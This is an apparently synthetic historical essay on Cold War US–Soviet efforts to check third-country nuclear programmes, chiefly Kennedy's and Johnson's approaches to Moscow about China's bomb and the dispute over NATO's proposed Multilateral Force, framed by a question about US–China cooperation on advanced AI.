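# Cold War superpower cooperation against third-country nuclear weapons programmes, and the US–China question for AI

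## Why both superpowers feared new nuclear powers, 1945–1962

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep countries that lack nuclear weapons from acquiring them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on part of this effort, although each kept forces that could destroy the other. They wrote a treaty together, aligned their rules on nuclear exports and, in 1977, both acted on Soviet intelligence about a test site in South Africa. The non-proliferation scholars William Potter and Sarah Bidgood recall in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (2018) that states without the bomb complained of "superpower collusion". Other attempts at joint action against third countries failed, and a superpower shielded some of these countries. The United States and China now face the question of whether to cooperate in a similar way over the most capable AI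 models.

### What a bomb programme needs

A country that wants a bomb needs fissile material, a design and, usually, a test. The fissile material, either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, is the hardest part to make. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, so an enrichment plant has to concentrate it. Plutonium forms in the fuel of an ordinary uranium reactor, and a chemical plant then has to extract it.

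Cost alone would stop few industrial countries from building nuclear weapons. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate that pooled the judgement of the American intelligence agencies, estimated that a minimum programme producing one or two weapons a year would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and $20–30 million a year after that. A programme producing fifteen to thirty weapons a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test. Missiles and modern bombers raised the cost much further.

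Design is the part of a nuclear weapons programme that outsiders can do least to stop. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment in which participants tried to design a bomb using only unclassified literature. Within three years they had a "credible" design, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*.

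Outsiders have more ways to restrict and monitor fissile material. They can refuse to sell uranium, reactors or enrichment equipment, or sell them only under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. They can also photograph the plants, though a photograph may not show what a plant is for. The CIA found the early stages of the plutonium route barely distinguishable from a peaceful programme, and states without the bomb already had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction. In China, US intelligence agencies misread photographs of a heavily guarded nuclear fuel plant. They believed the site held a small air-cooled reactor with buildings for chemical separation and metalwork, so they estimated that the reactor could make plutonium for at most two weapons a year and that China would probably not test before late 1964.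 China did test on 16 October 1964, but its bomb used enriched uranium rather than plutonium.

A nuclear test is the hardest step for a government to disguise. The agencies doubted that any country would stockpile weapons of its own design without testing them, unless it was under extreme pressure. A country could do without a test if an ally gave it detailed plans of a weapon that had already worked, which is one reason the superpowers' dealings with their allies mattered so much.

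### The Nth country problem

In 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and American officials called the question of who would come next the "fourth country problem". France became the fourth with a test in February 1960. Nobody could foresee how many others would follow, so the "fourth country" became the "Nth", as the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) recounts. In the year of the French test, Doty (1960), in *The Role of Smaller Powers*, counted twenty nations that could build nuclear weapons on their own, from Belgium and Poland to India and Australia, and expected at least six more within a decade. The law-journal article *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) opens with President John F. Kennedy's famous warning of March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might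 have the weapons in the 1970s.

Three months after Kennedy's warning, his own intelligence agencies gave a calmer assessment. They judged that eight countries besides France had the means to build a bomb within ten years, that only China had started, and that Israel would probably try unless outsiders deterred it. They estimated that, after deciding to go ahead, Canada would need one to two years to build a first device, West Germany four to five, and Japan five to six. The CIA thought that cost, opposition at home or abroad, and the lack of a strong motive held most of these countries back. Kennedy's number is therefore best read as a count of countries that could build the bomb. The Council for a Livable World counts nine states that have it today.

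Washington's analysts feared that a local war involving a new nuclear power would spread, though they did not expect any newcomer to upset the balance between East and West. Strategists called it "catalytic" war when a smaller nuclear power set off a fight between the large ones. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) says that the wish to prevent such a war and the wish to end nuclear competitions drove the later treaty negotiations. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts estimated in 1957 that new nuclear states would not materially increase the risk of general war over the next ten years, but in 1958 they estimated that the spread of nuclear weapons would in most cases raise that risk through the expansion of local conflicts.

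Washington also feared losing its freedom of action. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that the United States worked against the spread of the bomb to friends and foes alike, both to protect itself from nuclear attack and to preserve that freedom. Two predictions in the 1963 estimate support his argument. The first was that Chinese leaders with a bomb would believe the United States would hesitate before intervening on the Asian mainland, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented for lack of evidence. The second was that Arab governments would blame Washington for an Israeli bomb, however strongly it had disapproved.

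Moscow particularly feared a West Germany with access to nuclear weapons. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and West Germany was now rearming inside NATO, the Western military alliance. In October 1954 the West German government had pledged not to manufacture atomic weapons on its territory, but the pledge did not rule out receiving them from an ally or sharing in a force that others built. The CIA thought the Soviets worried both that West Germany would gain a voice in the proposed Multilateral Force, a jointly owned NATO fleet, and that it would form a partnership with France. This was an American assessment, but Irish diplomatic papers suggest the same. The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll relates in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* (2024) that Moscow objected to any appearance of West German control over nuclear weapons, and even to West German troops learning to handle them.

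### Soviet aid to China, American weapons in Europe

China was Moscow's second-greatest worry, and the Soviet Union had given it much of what it needed for a nuclear weapon. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) use Chinese and Russian archives to trace this aid and link it to Nikita Khrushchev's position at home. In 1954, Khrushchev wanted the Chinese leader Mao Zedong's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin, and he agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear energy. Soviet specialists helped build a research reactor and trained Chinese physicists. Mao intended from the start to use this help to build a weapon.

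In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao promptly backed him. On 15 October the Soviet and Chinese governments signed an agreement that went well beyond peaceful nuclear energy. Moscow promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, uranium hexafluoride to start the plant, and help with missiles. Shen and Xia firmly believe that Khrushchev was repaying a political debt, though this is an inference. But Soviet lecturers could explain only a bomb design from 1951, and Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's programme, concluded that Moscow intended to stay well ahead.

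In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan. Khrushchev then had to publicly extend nuclear protection to an ally whose next move he did not know. A patron, meaning a superpower that protects or arms a client state, always risks being drawn into a war that the client starts. A smaller quarrel over an American-made Sidewinder missile that had landed in China unexploded made matters worse. The Soviets asked to see it, and after months of delay the Chinese sent it with a crucial sensor missing.

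The teaching model of the bomb sat under guard in sealed railway cars while officials waited for an order to send it. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote to Beijing that it would hold the model back to avoid disturbing the nuclear test ban talks with the United States and Britain. Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's anger and his fear of Chinese belligerence than on the reason given in the letter. Still, by 1959 Moscow could cite negotiations with the West as a reason to refuse an ally a bomb. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left China by 23 August 1960 and took important blueprints with them.

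Their departure slowed China's bomb project considerably but did not stop it. The Chinese code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing later called that refusal a "blunder", since it came too late to end the programme and deprived Moscow of its leverage. That loss of leverage would matter again when Washington asked for Soviet help against China.

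The United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries in Europe under "dual key" arrangements, in which neither the host country nor the Americans could fire a weapon alone. In Potter and Bidgood's *Once and Future Partners* (2018), Potter writes that the Eisenhower administration put nuclear cooperation with allies ahead of agreements against the spread of the bomb. Some Pentagon officials even welcomed that spread, arguing that a nuclear-armed France and Japan would strengthen the West, while Moscow would never trust its East European allies with such weapons.

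Washington also had a non-proliferation argument for nuclear sharing. According to the 1957 estimate, West Germany would be less likely to build a bomb if it could count on access to American ones in a world war. Moscow saw the same arrangement as a first step towards a German bomb. American officials also had doubts by 1960, when the intelligence agencies wrote that stationing weapons on foreign soil was "not without risk". A few months later a congressional committee warned that coup plotters in a NATO country might seize the weapons.

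### Early common ground

The first attempt at joint control had failed in 1946. The United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous atomic activity and could punish violators without a veto in the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and neither side would accept the other's order.

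President Dwight Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He proposed an agency to promote civilian nuclear energy and hold fissile material for peaceful use. Moscow resisted at first, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and its inspectors later became the main instrument of safeguards. But the two governments were also competing. Each rushed to publish nuclear research for prestige, and by 1958, Potter notes, almost all the basic science of nuclear fission was available to any nation. Some critics believe that the programme helped to spread the bomb, an argument discussed in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

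Ireland, a small neutral country, put the spread of nuclear weapons on the UN's agenda in 1958. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that nuclear states stop supplying the weapons and that other states agree not to make them. He withdrew the full text for lack of support but obtained a vote on one paragraph, on the danger that more nuclear states would pose to peace. It passed by 37 votes to none, with the Soviet bloc in favour and the Western countries among the 44 abstentions.

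The United States objected to the Irish proposal because of its effect on NATO. In a telegram held by the National Security Archive, the State Department called it "highly undesirable" to accept implied moral commitments, without time limits, that might restrict what Western states could do later. In another, it complained that outsiders could hardly verify whether Moscow was passing weapons to its satellites' armies. Aiken kept submitting new drafts, and the Kennedy administration was willing to override its allies. In October 1961 NATO's council was still uneasy, and one delegation suggested wording that would separate the stationing of weapons on a country's soil from the "button pressing procedure". The Irish text did not address the matter. In December the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1665 by acclamation, which also spared the Irish a French objection. Both superpowers had now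 endorsed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, through a text that did not address their main disagreement.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Potter traces their extended cooperation on arms control directly to this crisis, after which both governments reconsidered the risks of nuclear weapons. Eight months after the crisis, however, the CIA still thought the Soviet wish to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was too weak to produce major policy changes.

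A common interest in restraining China was even harder to see. In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev defended China at length and told Kennedy that in its place the Soviet Union would probably have attacked Taiwan long ago. Kennedy left believing that relations between Moscow and Beijing were very good. *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang 2020) finds that Kennedy's administration did not agree on how deep the Sino-Soviet split was until after late 1962.

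### A scale of cooperation

Rivals can act together against a third country's programme in several ways, and some ask far more of them than others. In roughly rising order:

1. **Sharing intelligence.** One rival tells the other what it knows about the programme.
2. **Parallel diplomatic pressure.** Each presses the third country separately, towards the same end.
3. **Common rules.** Both back the same treaty, resolution or inspection system.
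4. **Common export limits.** Both withhold the same materials and equipment, or sell them only under safeguards.
5. **Acquiescence in the other's use of force.** One rival agrees, aloud or by silence, not to resist what the other does. The likeliest case is a preventive strike, an attack meant to destroy a capability before it exists or matures, when the target is not about to attack.
6. **Joint force.** Both take part in the attack.

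At the end of 1962, Washington and Moscow had the beginnings of common rules in the IAEA and a non-binding UN resolution. The ranking of cooperative steps from least to most demanding is only approximate, because how demanding a step is depends on the case. Sharing intelligence ranks lowest, yet Moscow risked exposing a spy in the South African navy when it told Washington about the country's nuclear test site in 1977.

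## American approaches to Moscow about China's bomb, 1963–1964

On 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that Cuba and China's nuclear programme worried Kennedy more than anything else. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics so badly that "it would be intolerable", and he wanted the United States ready to act if Beijing would not give up its programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, trace what followed through declassified American records. Over the next twenty months Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, sounded out Moscow at least three times about acting together against China, and the Soviet side declined each time.

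### Kennedy's alarm and the Joint Chiefs' advice

Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 January that the main purpose of the test ban talks with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, because China would be America's chief antagonist from the late 1960s onwards. He believed the Soviet leaders also wanted to use a treaty to put pressure on Beijing.

The next day W. Averell Harriman, a diplomat who had negotiated with Stalin in 1941, wrote to Kennedy outlining a bargain. Moscow dreaded a nuclear-armed Germany and Washington dreaded a nuclear-armed China, so Harriman thought the two could reach an understanding on both through a test ban and a non-proliferation agreement. After that, he wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear plants.

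In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how to persuade or force China to accept a test ban. Their reply of 29 April listed inducements such as trade and food aid, and much harsher measures: sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, air strikes on the nuclear plants, and even the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering memorandum General Curtis LeMay called the open use of force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and Beijing might break a treaty it had signed under duress.

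LeMay thought Soviet help would greatly improve the odds, and that in an air strike it could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence by the Chicoms" (Chinese Communists). The Chiefs doubted that Moscow would agree, but they recommended joint measures as the best means available. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, point out that the Chiefs assumed Moscow had more influence in Beijing than Washington did, and so underestimated the Sino-Soviet split.

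On 17 May Bundy had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and suggested a "private and serious exchange of views" on China's nuclear programme. Dobrynin would not discuss China and complained instead about the Multilateral Force (MLF), the proposed NATO missile fleet, which he said made it no easier for Moscow to deal with Chinese ambitions.

American officials went on planning for cooperation that Moscow had not offered. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drafted "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability", a paper in which the two superpowers would start with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and finish with joint air strikes on a small number of Chinese plants. On 21 June William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a White House meeting that with Soviet help the United States could handle the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on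 their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the State Department left it out when it published the entry.

### Harriman in Moscow, July 1963

Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. He told Harriman to impress on Khrushchev that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all", and to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Kennedy did not specify in the instruction what kind of action he had in mind.

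When Harriman asked Khrushchev about China at their first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev made a joke of it. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where the Chinese were and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing, if he could get a visa. Harriman tried again later, saying that before he left for home he wanted to talk about what would happen when China exploded its bomb.

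Khrushchev replied that it was not useful to discuss what might happen somewhere. He said that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that "so far" only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to accumulate them. He admitted that he and the Chinese disagreed about nuclear war, but said his "Chinese friends" would surely come to understand the Soviet position. When Harriman and the British delegate, Lord Hailsham, sided with him against Mao, he laughed and said Harriman wanted him expelled from the party, since people could now say that a capitalist supported his views, but quickly added that he was joking.

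At least fifteen people were in the room, and Harriman did not mention force. He kept raising China over the following days, and by 18 July had done so with both Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, "without anything to show for it", according to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He decided to say less about a non-proliferation agreement, which he had been using to bring up China, because the Soviets would probably respond by raising the MLF and American nuclear weapons in Europe.

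The last conversation took place on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the test ban. Khrushchev was in a generous mood and called Kennedy's June speech on peace the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. But he conceded nothing on China. According to the American telegram of 27 July, which Burr and Richelson quote, he played down the split with Beijing and rejected the idea that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union. He predicted that the bomb would make Beijing "more restrained", because those without nuclear weapons always shouted the loudest. He also said he could not help to isolate China over the test ban while France, an American ally, was refusing to join too.

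In September the State Department's intelligence bureau compared Khrushchev's private remarks that summer with Soviet public statements. Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, found the unconcern they expressed about a Chinese bomb only partly convincing. Khrushchev doubted that China would test within a year or two, but he was evasive when asked whether it might turn its weapons on the Soviet Union. He claimed that Chinese missiles would ease the Soviet burden by strengthening the communist bloc, which Hughes dismissed as probable bombast. Khrushchev also urged Washington to moderate China's behaviour by leaving Taiwan, recognising the government in Beijing and letting it into the United Nations before it had the bomb.

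### The test ban as a measure against China

Harriman negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had told Khrushchev that, in Washington's view, no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. On that view, the treaty would have kept China from acquiring one if China had signed and complied. But China was not going to sign, and the treaty gave the superpowers no way to make it do so. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* describes an earlier planning meeting, on 13 June, at which several American officials thought that a partial ban would have no real effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, although limiting that spread was its main objective.

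Harriman came to suspect that Khrushchev wanted the treaty for another purpose, which was to gain a strong advantage over Mao if nearly every government signed a popular treaty and China refused. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, told him that "all 130 countries" should join, and that the developing countries, especially in Africa, would then put great pressure on China. Moscow and Beijing were competing for these countries' support. Harriman considered the theory too nebulous to guide his negotiating, but by September Hughes had reached much the same view, that the treaty did not slow the Chinese programme but did put some of the blame on Beijing for pursuing one.

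The Chinese government had expected this. Between September 1962 and June 1963 it sent Moscow three memoranda protesting against Soviet talks with the Americans on non-proliferation. On 22 July, with Harriman still in Moscow, China's official news agency accused Washington of going "all out to woo Soviet co-operation" to keep China from becoming a nuclear power, the N.Z. Press Association reported. Two weeks later the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, told his American counterpart that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). He complained that the treaty left the United States free to test underground and to keep making weapons.

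On 15 August Beijing went further and published its account of how Moscow had promised it a sample bomb and then withheld it. It declared that China had long ceased to place any hope in the Soviet leaders. Moscow answered on 21 August by asking how many more bombs the imperialists would aim at the Chinese if they overstrained their economy to make a few of their own. Hughes noted that the Soviet government had never before argued in public against a Chinese bomb. Washington had thus gained some parallel diplomatic pressure on China, largely because of the Sino-Soviet quarrel, but this did not stop the Chinese from testing in the atmosphere fourteen months after the treaty was signed.

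### Did Kennedy intend a strike?

After Khrushchev refused, the Kennedy administration looked into acting without him. On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would damage and delay China's programme as much as possible. The next day Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to take steps to lessen the danger.

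In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed commando raids on the nuclear plants, with the United States supplying transport and technical help. McGeorge Bundy was "very interested" in ways to delay the programme. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the plant at Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing of Cuban exiles that had rested "more on hope than on realistic appraisals". The CIA and Chiang nonetheless agreed to set up a group to study raids. That autumn a Nationalist crew tried and failed to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou. The Americans believed there was a reactor there and wanted to know whether it was running, because they would not attack a running reactor.

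Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant to do. Gordon Chang published the first evidence in 1988 and portrayed him as militant. That same year, McGeorge Bundy wrote in a book on nuclear policy that it had all been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson side with Chang. They show that Kennedy pushed the agencies to look for ways to stop the programme and that Bundy himself had led much of the effort, including the approaches to Dobrynin and the talks with Chiang. The historian Lawrence Freedman holds that Kennedy had no definite plan.

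The most vivid testimony for Chang's side comes from William Foster. In an August 1964 interview that remained secret for thirty years, he recalled that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending "an anonymous airplane", perhaps American, perhaps Soviet, to take out the Chinese plants. Foster also believed that Kennedy would have given up the MLF in return for Soviet help. Kennedy did raise that possibility with his advisers before the Moscow talks, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected. Thinking out loud about an attack does not show that Kennedy had decided on one, however. According to Seaborg's diary, Foster himself proposed the "accidental drop" in June 1963, so his own enthusiasm may have influenced his memory of the president.

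Other facts support Freedman. The Joint Chiefs did not finish their plan for an air attack until mid-December 1963, three weeks after Kennedy's assassination, and no civilian official had analysed an attack in detail while he was alive. Kennedy doubted the only operation anyone described to him. The record shows that he wanted the option of force and encouraged others to prepare it, but it contains no order to attack. Burr and Richelson concede that nobody will ever know whether he would have gone ahead.

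### Robert Johnson's case against attacking

In October 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, circulated a detailed, hundred-page study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of military power in Asia "for the indefinite future". American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America, so Beijing would probably reserve its bombs for deterring an attack on its own territory. He worried more about the political effects, because frightened neighbours might accommodate China or want bombs of their own, and he advised Washington to reassure them. Robert Komer, a White House aide, observed that if China was likely to remain cautious, there was less reason to attack it.

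Robert Johnson completed a second study, on attacking the plants, in April 1964. He compared four methods and found serious problems with each:

- **An American air attack** would need a very large number of sorties to destroy the targets completely.
- **A Nationalist air attack** was beyond Taiwan's own means, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help.
- **Agents already in China** could not do the job, because the United States had none suitable.
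- **A Nationalist sabotage team** of about a hundred men, dropped by air, could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely.

He thought a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and perhaps keep Japan from moving in the same direction. But it would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, before China rebuilt its plants, probably underground and behind stronger air defences. Beijing might strike back at Taiwan or at American bases in the region. Critics abroad and at home would say that Washington could not accept China as a major power, or that it had risked a war over a weapon it had spent months dismissing as unimportant.

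He also warned that American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and the intelligence was worse than he knew. His study treated Baotou as the plant that saboteurs could most plausibly destroy and described the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". But Baotou was the fuel plant that American analysts had misidentified, and Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in mid-January, three months before he finished writing. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb's fissile material intact.

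Robert Johnson thought that other governments might accept force against a China that was openly flouting a worldwide arms control treaty. But China would probably have tested a bomb by the time the powers had negotiated such a treaty, and would then count, like France, as an existing nuclear power. France was also unlikely to support the treaty, and without French support the Soviets would not single out China. Johnson judged it "highly unlikely" that the Soviets would acquiesce in an American attack. He preferred to keep a covert raid in reserve in case China openly attacked one of its neighbours.

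Some officials disputed his conclusions. McGeorge Bundy complained in April 1964 that a paper based on them "defused the issue too much", because a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences than it suggested. That December George Rathjens, an official at Foster's agency, argued that the study gave too little weight to how a strike might discourage other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. He added that the loss of two or three major cities would devastate the United States far more than China. Rathjens had some evidence for his first point, since intelligence reports after the Chinese test suggested that the leaders of India and Japan were considering nuclear programmes. But he was arguing from a worst case, and he had no answer to the likelihood that China would rebuild.

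### The decision of September 1964

In August 1964 American satellites photographed a tower at Lop Nur, in the desert of western China. The intelligence agencies concluded that Lop Nur was a nuclear test site and could be ready within two months. But they still assumed that China's bomb would use plutonium, so they expected no test before the end of the year.

Rusk, McGeorge Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone met at the State Department on 15 September. They agreed that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the plants only if the United States and China were already fighting. But they left open joining Moscow in a warning to Beijing not to test, and even "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action". President Johnson approved all this the same day, and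 Rusk was to see Dobrynin soon. Johnson was then running for election as the candidate of peace and was anxious to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China.

That same day Khrushchev responded to Mao's hostile remarks about Soviet borders by threatening to defend those borders with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Bundy may have taken this as a sign that Moscow was ready to talk. There is no American record of Rusk raising China's bomb with Dobrynin, but Bundy raised it with him on 25 September, again proposing a private and serious talk.

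Dobrynin spoke frankly about the depth of the quarrel with China and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania". Yet he took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said that such weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States, and that the psychological effect a test would have in Asia did not matter to his government.

Burr and Richelson think this answer effectively settled the question of an attack. When a senior CIA official, Richard Helms, asked that month about action against the Chinese plants, White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut". On 29 September the State Department announced that China might test soon, hoping to lessen the shock. China tested on 16 October. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first and said it wanted to break the superpowers' monopoly. Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on the plants, but Washington offered him assurances instead.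 After the test, President Johnson appointed a committee under the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric. It also decided against recommending force and called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Why Moscow declined

Washington was asking the Soviet Union to turn on an ally. The Sino-Soviet alliance was still in force in 1963, despite the bitter quarrel between the two countries. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off talks in Moscow, possibly because Harriman's party was in the city. Mao was already telling communist parties around the world that Khrushchev had sold out to the imperialists. If word had leaked that Khrushchev was discussing an attack on China with an American envoy, Mao would have had proof. Some Soviet leaders were already unhappy about the quarrel, and Khrushchev was probably partly serious when he joked about being expelled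 from the party.

Khrushchev also hoped to mend the relationship with China. Hughes thought he genuinely regarded China's extremism as a phase that would pass, especially once Mao was gone, and that abandoning this hope would be "tantamount to giving up his communist faith". An attack would have made reconciliation much harder. Khrushchev believed China was many years from having a serious nuclear force, so he could wait.

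Moscow had few milder ways left to slow the programme. It had already withdrawn its specialists and ended almost all military aid, and trade had fallen so low that an economic boycott would have achieved little. Hughes thought the Soviets would use force only if a belligerent China with advanced weapons threatened their own security, and that by then they would probably have renounced the alliance and sided with the United States. Most of this is American inference from what Soviet officials chose to say, but Soviet conduct later in the decade gives it some support. In 1969, after fighting on the border, Moscow itself hinted at a strike.

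Germany mattered more to Moscow in 1963 than China's bomb did. The Soviet government had told Beijing that it could not give China nuclear weapons while it was trying to keep them from West Germany. If it now accepted the MLF, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would share, it would lose that argument and appear to discriminate against its own ally. Washington was asking for help against a Chinese bomb that Khrushchev called a distant danger, while promoting a fleet that he already considered dangerous. Kennedy saw that he might trade the MLF for Soviet help on China, but Harriman went to Moscow without an offer to give it up. Such an offer probably would not have won Soviet support for an attack on China, given Khrushchev's other reasons for refusing, but it might have led to a non-proliferation agreement sooner.

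## The dispute over a shared NATO nuclear force, 1960–1966

The shared NATO missile fleet that Dobrynin complained about in 1963 was never created, but for several years the plan for it kept Washington and Moscow from agreeing on a non-proliferation treaty. American officials promoted the fleet partly to keep West Germany from building a bomb, while Soviet officials believed it would help West Germany get one. Neither government wanted a West German bomb, but Washington had to restrain West Germany without losing it as an ally.

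### From five submarines to twenty-five ships

NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war because the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, many Europeans then began to doubt that the United States would defend them if its own territory was open to attack. Several governments considered building their own nuclear weapons, and West Germany worried others most.

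The United States responded by offering its allies a share in a common force. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter told NATO ministers in Paris that the United States could transfer five submarines with Polaris nuclear missiles to the alliance. The US president would keep sole control of the missiles through permissive action links, coded switches that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorization. Kennedy endorsed the proposal in May 1961, but one of his admirals later recalled that he embraced it "only as an idea", to be offered to the allies if they themselves wanted it.

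The plan took shape after Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962. Washington had just cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain needed to keep its ageing bombers useful. Kennedy offered Polaris missiles instead, to go on British submarines with British warheads. Britain would assign them to NATO but could use them independently if "supreme national interests" were at stake. The two leaders also promised to develop a "multilateral NATO nuclear force". Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, finds that their statement mixed two plans. In one, allies would place their national forces under NATO command. In the other, which became the MLF, they would jointly own a new force that no member could break up.

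Kennedy made France the same offer of missiles, and President Charles de Gaulle turned it down on 14 January 1963. Eight days later de Gaulle signed a cooperation treaty with the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. The treaty did not cover nuclear weapons, but the US government feared that a later agreement might and began to promote the MLF much harder.

In February 1963 Kennedy changed the plan from submarines to surface ships. By late 1964 the plan was for 25 ships. Each would have a crew from at least three countries and carry eight Polaris missiles with a range of 2,500 miles. No country would pay more than 40 per cent of the total cost, and West Germany would pay close to 70 per cent of the European share.

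### Who could fire the missiles

Washington told Moscow that no member could withdraw a ship or missile and put it under national command. Firing would require the American president's decision and the agreement of a set number of other members. Under the proposals of late 1964, the United States, Britain, West Germany, and either Italy or a smaller country serving in turn would decide. Each would have a veto, so West Germany could have stopped a launch but not ordered one.

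American negotiators avoided saying whether the United States would keep its veto permanently, arguing that nobody needed to settle this until the force existed. Robert Bowie, a former State Department official who helped devise the MLF, expected the unanimity rule to be replaced in time, either by some looser Atlantic arrangement or by a force that Europeans controlled alone, which diplomats called the "European option". Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, said in Brussels in November 1963 that "evolution of this missile fleet toward European control" was possible as Europe united.

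Shaker doubts that the United States would have given up its veto. He writes that State Department planners did not take the idea very seriously, though they often mentioned it to the Germans. Congress would also have had to change the law before anyone could share ownership of American warheads. But as long as American officials spoke of giving up the veto one day, they could not convince Moscow that it was a permanent safeguard.

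### What West Germany wanted

The evidence that West Germany wanted its own bomb is weak. No official questioned its 1954 pledge not to make one. The political scientist Karl Deutsch led a study of European attitudes between 1963 and 1965. Shaker reports that 95 per cent of the West Germans surveyed said a national nuclear force would not be worth the cost. Among their leaders, 34 per cent were clearly for an MLF inside NATO and 34 per cent were clearly against it. Many supporters said they backed it mainly because the Americans seemed to want it.

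The most alarming evidence on the other side concerns Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister. Selezneva quotes him as calling nuclear weapons "the symbol, the characteristic feature and decisive criterion of sovereignty". She takes the quotation from a 1964 statement by the Soviet news agency TASS, which had a strong motive to choose his most threatening words. But Strauss did distrust American promises to use nuclear weapons in Germany's defence, and he wanted Germany to have influence over the decision to use them.

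The government in Bonn had originally wanted a say over the short-range American weapons on its soil. It became a strong supporter of the MLF in the summer of 1963, after Washington and London had negotiated the test ban with hardly any consultation. It hoped the force would tie the United States to Europe, give Germany more influence in Washington and perhaps serve as a bargaining chip with Moscow over German reunification.

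The MLF also divided West Germany's governing party. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard, who had succeeded Adenauer in October 1963, and his foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, put the American alliance first, while Adenauer and Strauss gave priority to France. American officials feared that the MLF's failure would weaken Erhard and move West Germany closer to France.

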